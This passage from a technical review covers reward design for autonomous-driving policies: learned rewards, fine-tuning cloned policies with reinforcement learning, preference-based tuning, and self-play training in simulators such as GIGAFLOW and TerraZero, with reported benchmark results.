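Learned rewards can also make crashing the higher-scoring choice, so they need the same sanity checks as hand-written ones, but some are harder to check. A model such as DriveIRL's learns only from comparisons between trajectories in the same scene. Adding 100 points to every candidate in a scene changes none of the probabilities, so training can't distinguish the two versions. Rewards from different scenes therefore have no common scale, and adding them up over a whole drive to find the break-even crash rate gives a meaningless number. Huang and colleagues designed their reward to score a set of candidates, and they say more investigation is needed to know whether it would work for ordinary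 reinforcement learning.

Some learned rewards reflect the trade-offs chosen by a benchmark's designers rather than those people make when driving. *DriveReward* (2026) trained a model to predict the PDM score and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. The policy's closed-loop driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4, but results were still better when the PDM score was computed by rule.

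Since a learned reward is least reliable for rare dangers, most planners that use one also have separate safety limits. Rosbach and colleagues' planner rejects any trajectory that breaks its constraints, however high the trajectory's reward. Engineers can adjust such limits using evidence from the road. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* describes a system that refines its safety constraints each time a user takes over.

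The limits bring back a hand-set balance between safety and speed. DriveIRL's filter rejects any trajectory that would bring the self-driving car within 1.5 metres of the car ahead if that car suddenly braked at 3.5 m/s² and the self-driving car carried on for one second before braking at 2.5 m/s². At a steady 50 km/h, this requires a gap of about 31 metres. Letting the self-driving car brake at 3.5 m/s² as well would reduce the gap to about 22 metres. In dense city traffic, many people follow more closely than 31 metres, and the filter then removes the most human-like candidates before the learned reward can score them. That probably helps explain why, in Tomov and colleagues' road test, adding the filter made safety takeovers much rarer but doubled the rate of complaints about slow driving.

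## Copying first, then correcting with a reward

A cloned policy usually drives normally, but it is weakest just before a possible crash, where it has few examples to copy. A hand-written reward has nearly the opposite weakness, because engineers can easily penalize a crash but struggle to describe ordinary good driving. Many developers therefore clone human drivers first and then use reinforcement learning to reduce the remaining rare failures.

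### One objective with two terms

After cloning, engineers train the policy further with reinforcement learning in simulation. A realistic crash penalty would teach an untrained policy to stand still, but engineers can use one on a cloned policy because it already completes most drives.

If engineers trained on the reward alone from then on, the policy could lose the human habits it started with. They therefore add a term for staying close to human driving:

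objective = average return + λ × average log-probability of the human drivers' actions

Behaviour cloning maximises the second term, and the weight λ sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify departing from what people do.

Take the parked van again, with half of drivers pulling out when the oncoming car is six seconds away and 90% when it is eight. Suppose that the policy is clumsier than a person, and that pulling out ends in a crash once in 1,000 times at six seconds and once in 10,000 at eight. The reward is −1,000 for a crash and nothing else, so pulling out costs 1 point on average at six seconds and 0.1 at eight. If p is the probability that the policy pulls out, its objective at six seconds is

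−1 × p + λ × (0.5 × log p + 0.5 × log(1 − p))

The table gives the value of p that maximises this objective, and the same for eight seconds.

| λ | Pulls out at six seconds | Pulls out at eight seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 | 29% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 9% |

With λ at 10, the reward barely changes the policy. At 1, the policy takes the risky gap much less often and the safe gap about as often as before. At 0.01, it waits behind the van even when nearly every human would go. The reward has no progress term, so it doesn't penalize waiting, and only the human data keep the car moving.

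Real policies can go wrong in less predictable ways when they are only weakly tied to human driving. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this policy drift in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* and warn that a policy can even score lower than the clone it started from.

Engineers can also include the distance from the recorded human path in the reward, or penalise the policy for departing from a frozen copy of the clone. *SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy and penalises departures along the direction of travel only a fifth as heavily as sideways ones. The reward can therefore change the car's speed more easily than its path.

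With human data, the reward can also be short. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Nuro, combines the two methods partly because a reward for human-like driving is difficult to define. The policy can learn following distance, gentle braking and infrequent lane changes from the recordings. The reward then has to cover only what the recordings lack, mainly collisions and leaving the road. However, the policy keeps these habits only as long as it stays close to the recorded driving, so anything missing from the reward may get worse as training moves the policy away.

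### Waymo's combined policy

CIRL, one of the systems whose reward ranked crashing above parking, combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator in 2018. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) believe *Imitation Is Not Enough* was the first paper to do so with large amounts of real driving data. They used more than 100,000 miles recorded in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to have a collision or near miss in them.

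The reward has two terms, with distances in metres:

collision term = min(distance to the nearest vehicle − 1, 0)

off-road term = min(distance inside the road edge − 1, 0), but never below −2

A car that passes 40 centimetres from the van gets −0.6 at that moment, and one that leaves more than a metre gets 0. No action gets a positive reward, so a car parked well away from everything scores as highly as a perfect drive. Lu and colleagues could use this reward because the imitation term trained the policy to move. They trained on both terms together, with eight reinforcement-learning updates for each imitation update. Later work separated imitation and reinforcement learning more clearly into two stages.

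They tested each policy in simulated traffic that followed its recorded movements. A segment counted as a failure if the car hit anything or left the road. These are the results after training on the hardest tenth of the data:

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
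| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation and 55% less often than plain cloning. Over all segments, adversarial imitation did slightly better than the combined policy, though the difference is no larger than the variation between training runs. As a share of the distance the human drove, the combined policy covered about nine percentage points less than adversarial imitation.

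Part of that lost progress came from the choice of training data. When Lu and colleagues trained the combined policy on all segments instead of the hardest tenth, its progress was 95%, though that figure is imprecise because progress varied a lot between runs. Its failure rate on the hardest segments rose to 3.7%. Training on harder scenes seems to have made the policy more cautious, as a larger crash penalty would. In a separate experiment, adding a small reward for progress made the car go considerably farther without much loss of safety, but a large reward made it drive worse.

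Lu and colleagues also sorted 80 failures by type, 40 from the combined policy and 40 from adversarial imitation. The combined policy had eight glancing collisions, compared with 16 for adversarial imitation, and ran off the road twice, compared with eight times. But seven of its failures began with the car encroaching on another lane, which never happened with adversarial imitation. The reward had no term for lanes. In another 15 of the combined policy's failures, compared with six for adversarial imitation, a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Real drivers would have braked in some of those cases. Others may be real failures caused by driving more slowly than surrounding drivers expect.

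### Practice without a crash penalty

In a later study from Waymo, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, used two separate stages. They worked on the policies that control simulated traffic, not on the company's own car. They cloned recorded road users, then let the policy control all of them at once, with this reward at each step:

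reward = −(distance from the recorded position) − w × (1 if touching another road user, otherwise 0)

They varied w and measured the results on a public Waymo benchmark. The benchmark's collision score is higher when collisions are as rare as in real traffic.

| Training | Collision score | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 0.54 | 6.3 m |
| Fine-tuned, w = 0 | 0.83 | 2.4 m |
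| Fine-tuned, w = 2 | 0.86 | 2.4 m |
| Fine-tuned, w = 5 | 0.84 | 2.8 m |
| Fine-tuned, w = 10 | 0.83 | 3.1 m |

Training with no collision penalty (w = 0) achieved about nine tenths of the best improvement in the collision score. The policy earned reward only for staying near the human path, but it had to continue from its own earlier mistakes, practice that cloning never gives it. Raising w above 2 made the collision score worse. Peng and colleagues suspect this is because collisions are rare and noisy events to learn from, while distance from the human path provides information at every step.

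Fine-tuning also helped more than enlarging the network. A fine-tuned network with 1 million parameters scored 0.60 on the benchmark's overall measure of realism, while one with 10 million trained only by cloning scored 0.55.

### RAD, CarPlanner and Alpamayo-R1

Both Waymo studies gave the policy a structured description of the scene. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an end-to-end policy that drives from camera images, so their simulator had to produce realistic images wherever the car went. They built it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from recorded video and renders it from new viewpoints. They trained the policy first on 2,000 hours of human driving, then in 3,968 reconstructed scenes of dense, risky traffic, and tested it in another 337.

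The reward consists of four penalties: for hitting something that moves, hitting something fixed, straying too far from the human's path, and pointing too far from the human's heading. Any of these ends the drive. Gao and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning with imitation and compared several ratios, always starting from the clone:

| Training after cloning | Scenes with a collision | Forward jerk |
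|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 3.93 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% | 4.20 |
| Four reinforcement steps per imitation step | 8.9% | 4.50 |
| Eight reinforcement steps per imitation step | 12.5% | 5.29 |

The mixture did better than either method alone. In the 337 test scenes, the best ratio reduced collisions from 77 to 30. It beat the eight-to-one ratio by only 12 scenes, which could be partly chance, and the ratios were compared on the same scenes used for the paper's main result. The paper reports a collision rate three times lower than those of the imitation methods VAD, GenAD and VADv2, but these differ from RAD in design as well as in training. RAD's rate is 2.6 times lower than that of its own imitation-only version.

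Forward jerk, which makes the ride less comfortable and isn't in the reward, rose by 14% at the best ratio, although sideways jerk fell by a fifth. Gao and colleagues also tried removing parts of the reward. Of the six versions, the one with all four penalties had the fewest collisions and the most forward jerk. One likely reason is that braking harder prevents more collisions.

The effect on progress is unknown because none of the nine published measures records it. RAD compares the car's position with the nearest point on the human's path, so a car that follows the path far behind the human gets no penalty. Some of the avoided collisions could come from driving slowly. However, the simulated traffic discourages slow driving, because replayed vehicles never brake for the car, as real drivers usually would. If the car slows down, it can be hit from behind, and RAD's training then encourages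 it to accelerate.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CarPlanner*, rewarded a planner for staying close to the human's path, avoiding collisions and keeping to the drivable area. They trained it among simulated road users who followed predicted movements and also did not react to the car. They tried predictions that did react, but saw no improvement. They claim CarPlanner is the first planner trained by reinforcement learning to beat the best imitation-based and rule-based planners on nuPlan. But when CarPlanner drives, a hand-written score for safety, comfort and progress helps choose among its trajectories, so the result does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

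NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) extends this method to a model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a trajectory. The reward also covers the quality of that reasoning, as judged by a larger model, and whether the trajectory matches the reasoning. If the model writes that it should wait for the oncoming car and then pulls out, it loses reward even if nothing goes wrong.

### Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own terms

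Many recent papers fine-tune on NAVSIM with rewards built from the same kinds of terms as the PDM score. Both Lian and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation. The policy proposes several trajectories for one scene, a program gives each a reward, and training makes a trajectory more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

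Dividing by the standard deviation can undo the balance that the reward's designers chose. Suppose three of four trajectories score 1 and the other crashes and scores 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the crash has an advantage of −1.7. In another scene, three trajectories score 1 and the other breaks only a comfort limit and scores 0.83. The average is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the uncomfortable trajectory also has an advantage of −1.7. A crash still ranks below an uncomfortable trajectory in the same scene, but the policy can get an equally strong correction for a crash in one scene and for discomfort in another.

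Lian and colleagues compared published planners with and without reinforcement learning. TransFuser and ReCogDrive are end-to-end planners, and PaIR-Drive is the team's own method. All figures are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Planner | PDM score | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, cloned | 84.0 | 97.7 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 100.0 |
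| TransFuser, group relative tuning | 87.9 | 98.0 | 94.7 | 88.5 | 100.0 |
| TransFuser with PaIR-Drive | 89.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 93.1 |
| ReCogDrive, cloned | 86.8 | 98.3 | 95.1 | 81.1 | 100.0 |
| ReCogDrive, group relative tuning | 89.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 99.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the collision scores. TransFuser improved mostly in progress, and ReCogDrive mostly in staying on the road. But collisions fell sharply in Waymo's and RAD's experiments, probably because those tests used scenes chosen because they were dangerous and rewards with no progress term.

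PaIR-Drive tries to prevent policy drift by training two networks side by side. The first imitates human drivers, while the second starts from a human trajectory, explores variations on it and learns from the reward. On the road, the second network starts from the first network's trajectory instead, and a third network predicts the reward of each variation and picks the best.

This improved TransFuser's collision score more than ordinary tuning did, but comfort fell from 100.0 to 93.1. The second comfort term in the extended PDM score, which checks whether successive plans agree with each other, fell from 87.7 to 74.2. The total extended score still rose from 79.7 to 86.6. Under the published weights, the two comfort losses together lower the total by only about two points, while the scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, which both improved, multiply the whole score. Lian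 and colleagues improved the result under those weights, but a passenger might want a different balance between comfort and safety.

SimWAM scores 91.9, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. It covers 86.5% of the possible distance, compared with 87.5% for humans, and its comfort is practically the same. The largest gap is in keeping a safe time to collision, where SimWAM scores 96.1 and humans score 100.

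### Corrections from human judgement

All these rewards depend on somebody choosing terms and weights. Engineers can instead ask people which of two trajectories they prefer, fit a reward to the answers, and adjust the policy to increase that reward. The usual model says that

probability that a person prefers A to B = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is the reward. This is the maximum-entropy model with only two trajectories to choose from. The difference is that people judge the trajectories without having to drive them, so they can compare manoeuvres that no careful driver would record.

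If 75% of people prefer a patient wait behind the van to an ordinary pull-out, the wait's reward must be higher by ln(75/25), or 1.1 points. If 95% prefer the wait to a pull-out that misses the oncoming car by half a metre, the wait's reward must be higher by ln(95/5), or 2.9 points. The near miss therefore scores about 1.8 points lower than the ordinary pull-out. Recordings of careful drivers could not have shown this difference.

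It is still hard to set the penalty for an actual crash. If everyone prefers waiting to crashing, raising the penalty keeps improving the fit to their choices, as it does with recordings that contain no crashes. People could compare a small risk of a crash with a long delay, but most find such odds hard to judge. They also usually judge the driving from a screen, where hard braking looks milder than it feels.

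Sadigh and colleagues introduced this way of learning a driving reward in 2017. They repeatedly asked people which of two short trajectories of a simulated car they preferred, and fitted a weighted sum of features to the answers. A program chose each new pair so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining sets of weights as possible. If every answer ruled out half of the remaining sets, ten answers would leave about one in a thousand.

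Developers can also skip the separate reward. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, changes the policy directly by lowering

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))])

A is the preferred trajectory and B the rejected one. π(A) and π₀(A) are the probabilities of A under the policy and the frozen clone, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Training lowers the loss by making A more likely and B less likely than they were under the clone. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the clone, so β has much the same role as λ.

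*DriveDPO* (2025) applies this method to driving, but takes its comparisons from rule-based safety scores instead of human raters. Lian and colleagues report that the tuning raised the model's PDM score from 88.8 to 90.0, its collision score from 97.9 to 98.5 and its time-to-collision score from 93.6 to 94.8. Progress rose by only 0.3 points, and comfort fell by 0.1. Safety improved modestly with almost no loss of comfort, although the rules that chose the preferred trajectories resemble those that computed the final score.

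*DriveDPO* contrasts its approach with TrajHF, which uses reinforcement learning to bring trajectories closer to human driving style but does not explicitly account for safety. People can probably judge style better than a formula can, but a rule can detect an overlap between two vehicles more reliably than a tired rater.

### When the reward is also the test score

If developers train a policy to increase a score, a higher score shows that the training worked, but not that the car drives better in ways the score omits. PDM-Closed had the same problem, since it chose its trajectories with nearly the same formula used to score them. Learned policies can exploit a formula's gaps more thoroughly because they train on it over thousands of scenes.

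Lian and colleagues took DiffusionDrive, a planner trained by imitation, and used a network that predicts the reward to choose among its trajectories. This raised its PDM score from 88.1 to 90.2 without any reinforcement learning on the planner. The full PaIR-Drive method, choosing the best of six trajectories, reached 94.0, so roughly a third of the total gain came from selecting by predicted score.

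Applying PaIR-Drive to human trajectories raised their score from 94.7 to 95.5. In some scenes this clearly corrects bad driving. The dataset includes a driver in Las Vegas who turns left against a traffic light and one in Singapore who drives in the oncoming lane. In the scenes where humans had low extended scores, compliance with traffic lights rose from 70.4 to 77.5. But over the full test set, much of the gain came from covering more distance, 89.6% of the maximum possible under the formula, up from 87.4%. Since people may slow down for good reasons, that part of the gain is weak evidence of better driving.

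A better test measures something the reward leaves out. The reward left out progress in Lu and colleagues' study and forward jerk in RAD, and both got worse. In another such test, Peng and colleagues ranked 64 planners in their simulated traffic and compared that ranking with the one from replayed traffic. With the smaller network, fine-tuning greatly improved the collision score but raised the rank correlation only from 0.859 to 0.865. Replayed traffic is an imperfect standard, however, because it cannot react to the planner.

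The most encouraging evidence comes from Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, written mainly at Mercedes-Benz. They skipped cloning and trained a small network by reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on closeness to the recorded human:

reward = a × exp(−b × position error / distance the human moved in that step) + (1 − a) × exp(−c × speed error)

The division allows a larger position error at higher speeds. A collision, leaving the road or straying too far from the human ends the drive with a fixed penalty. The reward has no terms for jerk, time to collision or traffic rules, but Canevaro and colleagues evaluated the policy with nuPlan's score, which measures more than closeness to a human. They used a version of the test in which other cars react, although the policy had trained with replayed traffic.

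| Training of the same network | nuPlan score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 32.4 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 58.7 |
| Imitation plus safety reward, as in Lu and colleagues | 78.1 |
| Closeness to the human, in closed loop | 86.5 |

Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains on a score it was not trained to increase. But the size of the gain is misleading, because cloning works unusually badly with this network. Other cloned planners score between 77 and 83 on the same test. When Canevaro and colleagues adapted the networks of three such planners to their method, scores rose by 1.3 to 5.3 points. The reward and the test also overlap somewhat. Both penalise collisions, and a car that stays beside the recorded human automatically makes good progress.

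*DriveReward*'s policy also improved in closed-loop driving after training on predictions of the PDM score, another sign that such gains can carry over to a different test. Neither experiment includes human judgements, but Waymo's end-to-end driving benchmark does. It covers rare situations, in 4,021 clips by Xu and colleagues' count. Human raters score several possible trajectories for a scene, and a planner does well if its trajectory is close to those they rated highly. Zhao and colleagues describe SimWAM's results on this benchmark as competitive. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, developers would have to compare the raters' scores for the tuned policy and the cloned policy it started from, and keep those scores out of the training reward.

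## Training on a reward with little or no human driving

Some developers have good reasons to skip the cloning stage and train a policy from scratch on a hand-written reward. Recordings of human driving are mostly uneventful, and collecting them takes cars, drivers and years. A policy that only copies them also never practises recovering from its own mistakes. A simulator can produce blocked roads and near misses in any quantity, and each decision the policy makes affects the situation it faces next.

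Realistic traffic for training used to be hard to simulate, because replayed cars never react and rule-based cars react in only a few ways. In self-play, copies of the policy being trained drive the other cars. As the policy improves, so do the drivers around it, and the situations become harder without anyone designing them. Self-play also produced superhuman players of Go and chess.

### How GIGAFLOW trains a policy

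*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained without any human data in GIGAFLOW, a simulator from Apple. GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world uses one of eight synthetic road maps, which the simulator stretches, skews or mirrors at random. A world holds up to 150 road users, which start in random places and have to reach random goals.

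The simulator gives each road user the positions and speeds of its neighbours, points along the lanes and road edges, and the state of the traffic lights, with some noise. It produces no images and does not provide the neighbours' goals. One network with six million parameters controls every road user, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

Road users earn reward for reaching their goals, keeping to the middle of the lane and staying aligned with it. They lose reward for colliding, running red lights or stop signs, and exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, although a later paper counts nine individually tuned terms in it.

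The weights on these terms differ from one road user to the next. The program draws them at random and gives them to the network as an extra input, so the network learns what to do under each set of weights. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used the same scheme at the University of Tartu in Estonia, and their published ranges show how it works. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. Hitting another vehicle costs

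C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second)

where C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 36 km/h (10 metres per second), a crash costs a car with C = 1 two points, as much as it earns in 40 seconds of driving. A car with C = 0.1 earns the cost back in four seconds, so it can afford to take gaps that the first car should leave alone. Neither car receives the other's weights, so both have to cope with drivers whose caution they don't know. In GIGAFLOW, some cars learn to drive cautiously, others often run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

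Random reward weights probably also help keep the policy from learning to stand still. A car with a very small crash penalty gets more reward from driving than from standing still, even early in training. Cars with larger penalties share the same network, so they benefit from what it learns about steering. Raising the crash penalty in stages, as Knox and colleagues propose, would have a similar effect.

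Engineers can change the driving style after training by adjusting the reward weights, which a cloned policy does not normally allow, though this control is imprecise. In the Tartu experiment, cars left the road more often when the penalty for doing so was very low, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no difference.

GIGAFLOW discards up to 80% of its experience, mainly ordinary driving whose outcome the network already predicts well, but it still needs a lot. In one test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million simulated steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion, some could merge, and after 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. By then the policy had driven about 90 million km.

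The simulator makes this affordable because it covers 7.2 million km an hour for less than 5 dollars per million km. A full run of 1.6 billion km takes under ten days and, at that rate, costs less than 8,000 dollars.

### Results against planners trained on human data

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single GIGAFLOW policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, and report that it beat the best earlier result on all three. On nuPlan with reacting traffic, it scored 93.8 out of 100. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 85.4 for FlowDrive, the best planner in its comparison trained by imitation alone. GIGAFLOW's lead is much smaller over PDM-Closed, which scores 92.1 and also uses no human data.

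Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined the policy's 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and blamed the policy for none. Nine came from sensor noise or an invalid starting position, four from pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting, and two from other drivers running red lights. In Waymax, they judged five of 187 collisions avoidable and the policy's fault. The team was assessing its own system, though it released videos of every reported infraction.

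The policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents in self-play, where every other driver was a copy of it. This is strong evidence that the policy drives safely among copies of itself, but weaker evidence that it would do so among people.

"Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" also describes the GIGAFLOW policy's driving as naturalistic. A Waymo benchmark measures this by comparing the speeds, accelerations and distances of simulated road users with those in recordings. On the 2023 version, the policy scored 0.619, a little over halfway from the score for road users that never move (0.501) to the score for real recordings (0.722).

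### One reward term or many

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue for a much simpler reward. Their policy learns among the simulator's own traffic, without self-play, and its reward at each step is

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × soft penalties − T

Each soft penalty is a number between 0 and 1. It equals 1 while the car follows a rule, such as the speed limit, and is lower while the car breaks it. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts T, which is 1, from the reward. A whole route is worth 100 points, so a car can't collect reward indefinitely.

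They compared this with the reward of Roach, a well-known CARLA planner, which adds up separate terms for speed, position and heading. Rules calculate the desired value of each. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so the speed term rewards a car for standing still. In CARLA, lights are red for a long time and green only briefly, so some policies learned to sit through the green and collect more reward at the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching green lights.

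Jaeger and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on each reward with two batch sizes. The batch size is the number of examples that the algorithm averages over before it adjusts the network. The table gives CARLA driving scores out of 100:

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, the Roach policy got stuck in place on many routes while scoring well on position and heading. The best results for the two rewards, 34 and 38, differ by less than the variation between training runs. The simple reward's main advantage is that it works with large batches, which let many computers collect experience at once. The CaRL policy scored 64 when trained on 300 million samples, compared with 31 when trained on 10 million.

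The simple reward fails Knox and colleagues' basic check, because a car that crashes halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that a beginner would not lose reward by setting off. Suppose the delivery van blocks the road at the halfway point and never leaves. Waiting earns nothing more. Passing earns 50 points if it works and loses 1 if it ends in a crash, so passing has the higher average return unless the chance of a crash is above 98%. The reward therefore encourages reckless driving when no safe gap will come. If one will come, waiting for it is better, because a crash forfeits the rest of the route and a short delay loses little reward.

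The experiment compares only two rewards, so it doesn't show whether short rewards are better in general. GIGAFLOW's reward has many terms, and training on it worked well with batches of 256,000. Roach's trouble seems to come from what its terms reward. The car scores at every step for matching a rule-based planner's target speed, so it can collect reward without making progress.

### Traffic that the policy has not met

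Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, compared a simple reward with a complex one. The simple reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, while the complex one added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. They trained a policy on each reward by self-play for 100 billion steps, then tested both policies in 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings.

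The policy trained on the simple reward almost never caused a collision when the other cars were driven by copies of itself. When the other cars followed the intelligent driver model, a standard set of rules for staying in lane and keeping a gap, its collision rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve with more training. The difference was even larger for the policy trained on the complex reward. Under both rewards, the policy became too dependent on its training partners.

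It still drove better than its rivals in these scenes. SMART is a traffic model trained by imitation on Waymo's recordings. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, and otherwise up to 100 for comfort and lane keeping:

| Planner | Among self-play copies | Among rule-based cars | Among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, simple reward | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
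| SMART, imitation | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |
| PDM-Closed, rules | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |

PDM-Closed never trained with the self-play cars, but it also scores higher among them than among the other two kinds. The self-play cars must therefore be easier to drive among, perhaps because they are good at avoiding others. This means the drop in the first row overstates how much the self-play policy depends on familiar partners, and the collision rates are better evidence of that dependence. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, most of them routine, PDM-Closed beat the self-play policy in all three kinds of traffic.

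Distelzweig and colleagues credit GIGAFLOW's random reward weights with narrowing the gap, though this took very long training. They also trained a policy with random weights, mainly to provide varied traffic. Its cautious setting puts more weight on safety but caused slightly more collisions than the normal one, which they attribute to hesitation in dense traffic.

### Self-play with other drivers in the mix

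To prepare the policy for unfamiliar traffic, Wu and colleagues at the self-driving company Applied Intuition added such traffic to the training. TerraZero uses real road maps from driving datasets but none of the recorded driving. It fills the roads with cars driven by copies of the policy, rule-based cars, parked vehicles, roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. The reward is based on GIGAFLOW's, with random weights.

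Here is how it compares on nuPlan with reacting traffic. Diffusion Planner learned by imitation, and the self-play policy with the simple reward is the one from Distelzweig and colleagues:

| Planner | Total score | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 82.7 | 93.1 | 85.9 | 89.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 97.9 | 90.3 | 94.7 |
| Self-play, simple reward | 67.2 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 39.2 |
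| CaRL | 90.6 | 97.1 | 91.3 | 88.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | 93.8 | 98.4 | 93.6 | 96.4 |
| TerraZero | 94.2 | 99.0 | 92.9 | 97.9 |

The comfort scores are the best argument for a detailed reward. The policy whose reward has no comfort term makes as much progress as the leaders but scores very poorly on comfort. CaRL includes comfort among its soft penalties and does far better, and the two systems with separate comfort terms do best. The systems also differ in size, training time and traffic, so the table can't isolate the effect of the reward, but self-play doesn't encourage gentle braking unless the reward accounts for it.

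TerraZero's lead is larger on InterPlan, a set of 80 rare and difficult scenes such as accident sites and overtaking with oncoming traffic. It scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner, which is rule-based, and 37.0 for FlowDrive. This suggests that training in a simulator can prepare a policy for situations that are scarce in recordings. However, TerraZero trained on scenes much like these, and its traffic included rule-based cars like those in nuPlan. The team also set the policy's reward weights separately for each benchmark, so the scores may partly reflect tuning to the test. On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, the policy avoided at-fault collisions in 95.5% of scenes but scored 67.1 on progress, its weakest component.

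### What the reward left out in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues plan to drive a real car in Tartu, so they trained their policies on a detailed map of the city and then examined what the policies had learned. The better policy collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW. Their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on at most 630 years of simulated driving versus 9,500, so the results don't refute GIGAFLOW. They are more useful for showing how policies trained this way can fail.

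The reward penalised crossing a stop line while the light was red. On the map, that line covers only the lane entering the junction, and the policy sometimes drove round it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected in CARLA. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the reward, also counts a violation if a car has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

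The policy also ignored stop signs, as the team had expected. Their map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu, so they did not penalize the policy for driving past either. In 62% of the 117 violations the team watched, there was nobody to give way to. In another 24%, the car gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a danger.

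The team also tested who gives way in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one coming from a side road with a give-way line, timed so that the cars would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome only once. The copies of the policy had settled on a way of deciding who goes first that did not depend on the line. It works as long as both drivers use it, but a person on the main road would keep going, and a person on the side road would not expect the other car to brake.

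The policy relied on cooperation in other ways too. It would pull out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching, as with the delivery van. Both cars braked in time but then stood facing each other, because neither the policy nor CARLA's rule-based driver would give way. The policy gave way to pedestrians walking over a crossing in 85% of cases, mostly by passing behind them instead of stopping. This avoids a collision but would alarm the pedestrians.

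Engineers could add reward terms for all this, but some are hard to write. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising a car for being in the junction while the light is red, but they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a line. They propose learning such behaviour from human data.

### Adding a little human driving

Driving, unlike chess, is partly a matter of coordination. Two cars can pass each other safely if both keep right or both keep left, and a reward for avoiding collisions is equally satisfied by either. Self-play settles on one of the solutions that work, which may not be the one people use. Human-regularised self-play addresses this by adding a penalty to the reward-based training:

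penalty = λ × average over situations of the sum over actions of h × log(h / p)

Here h is the probability of an action under a policy cloned from human driving, which researchers call the anchor, and p is its probability under the policy in training. Suppose the anchor waits behind the van 90% of the time. If the policy in training does the same, the penalty is zero. If it waits half the time, the penalty is 0.37λ, and at 10% of the time, it is 1.76λ. This resembles the combined objective for correcting a clone, but the policy starts untrained, and the penalty applies in the situations the policy itself gets into.

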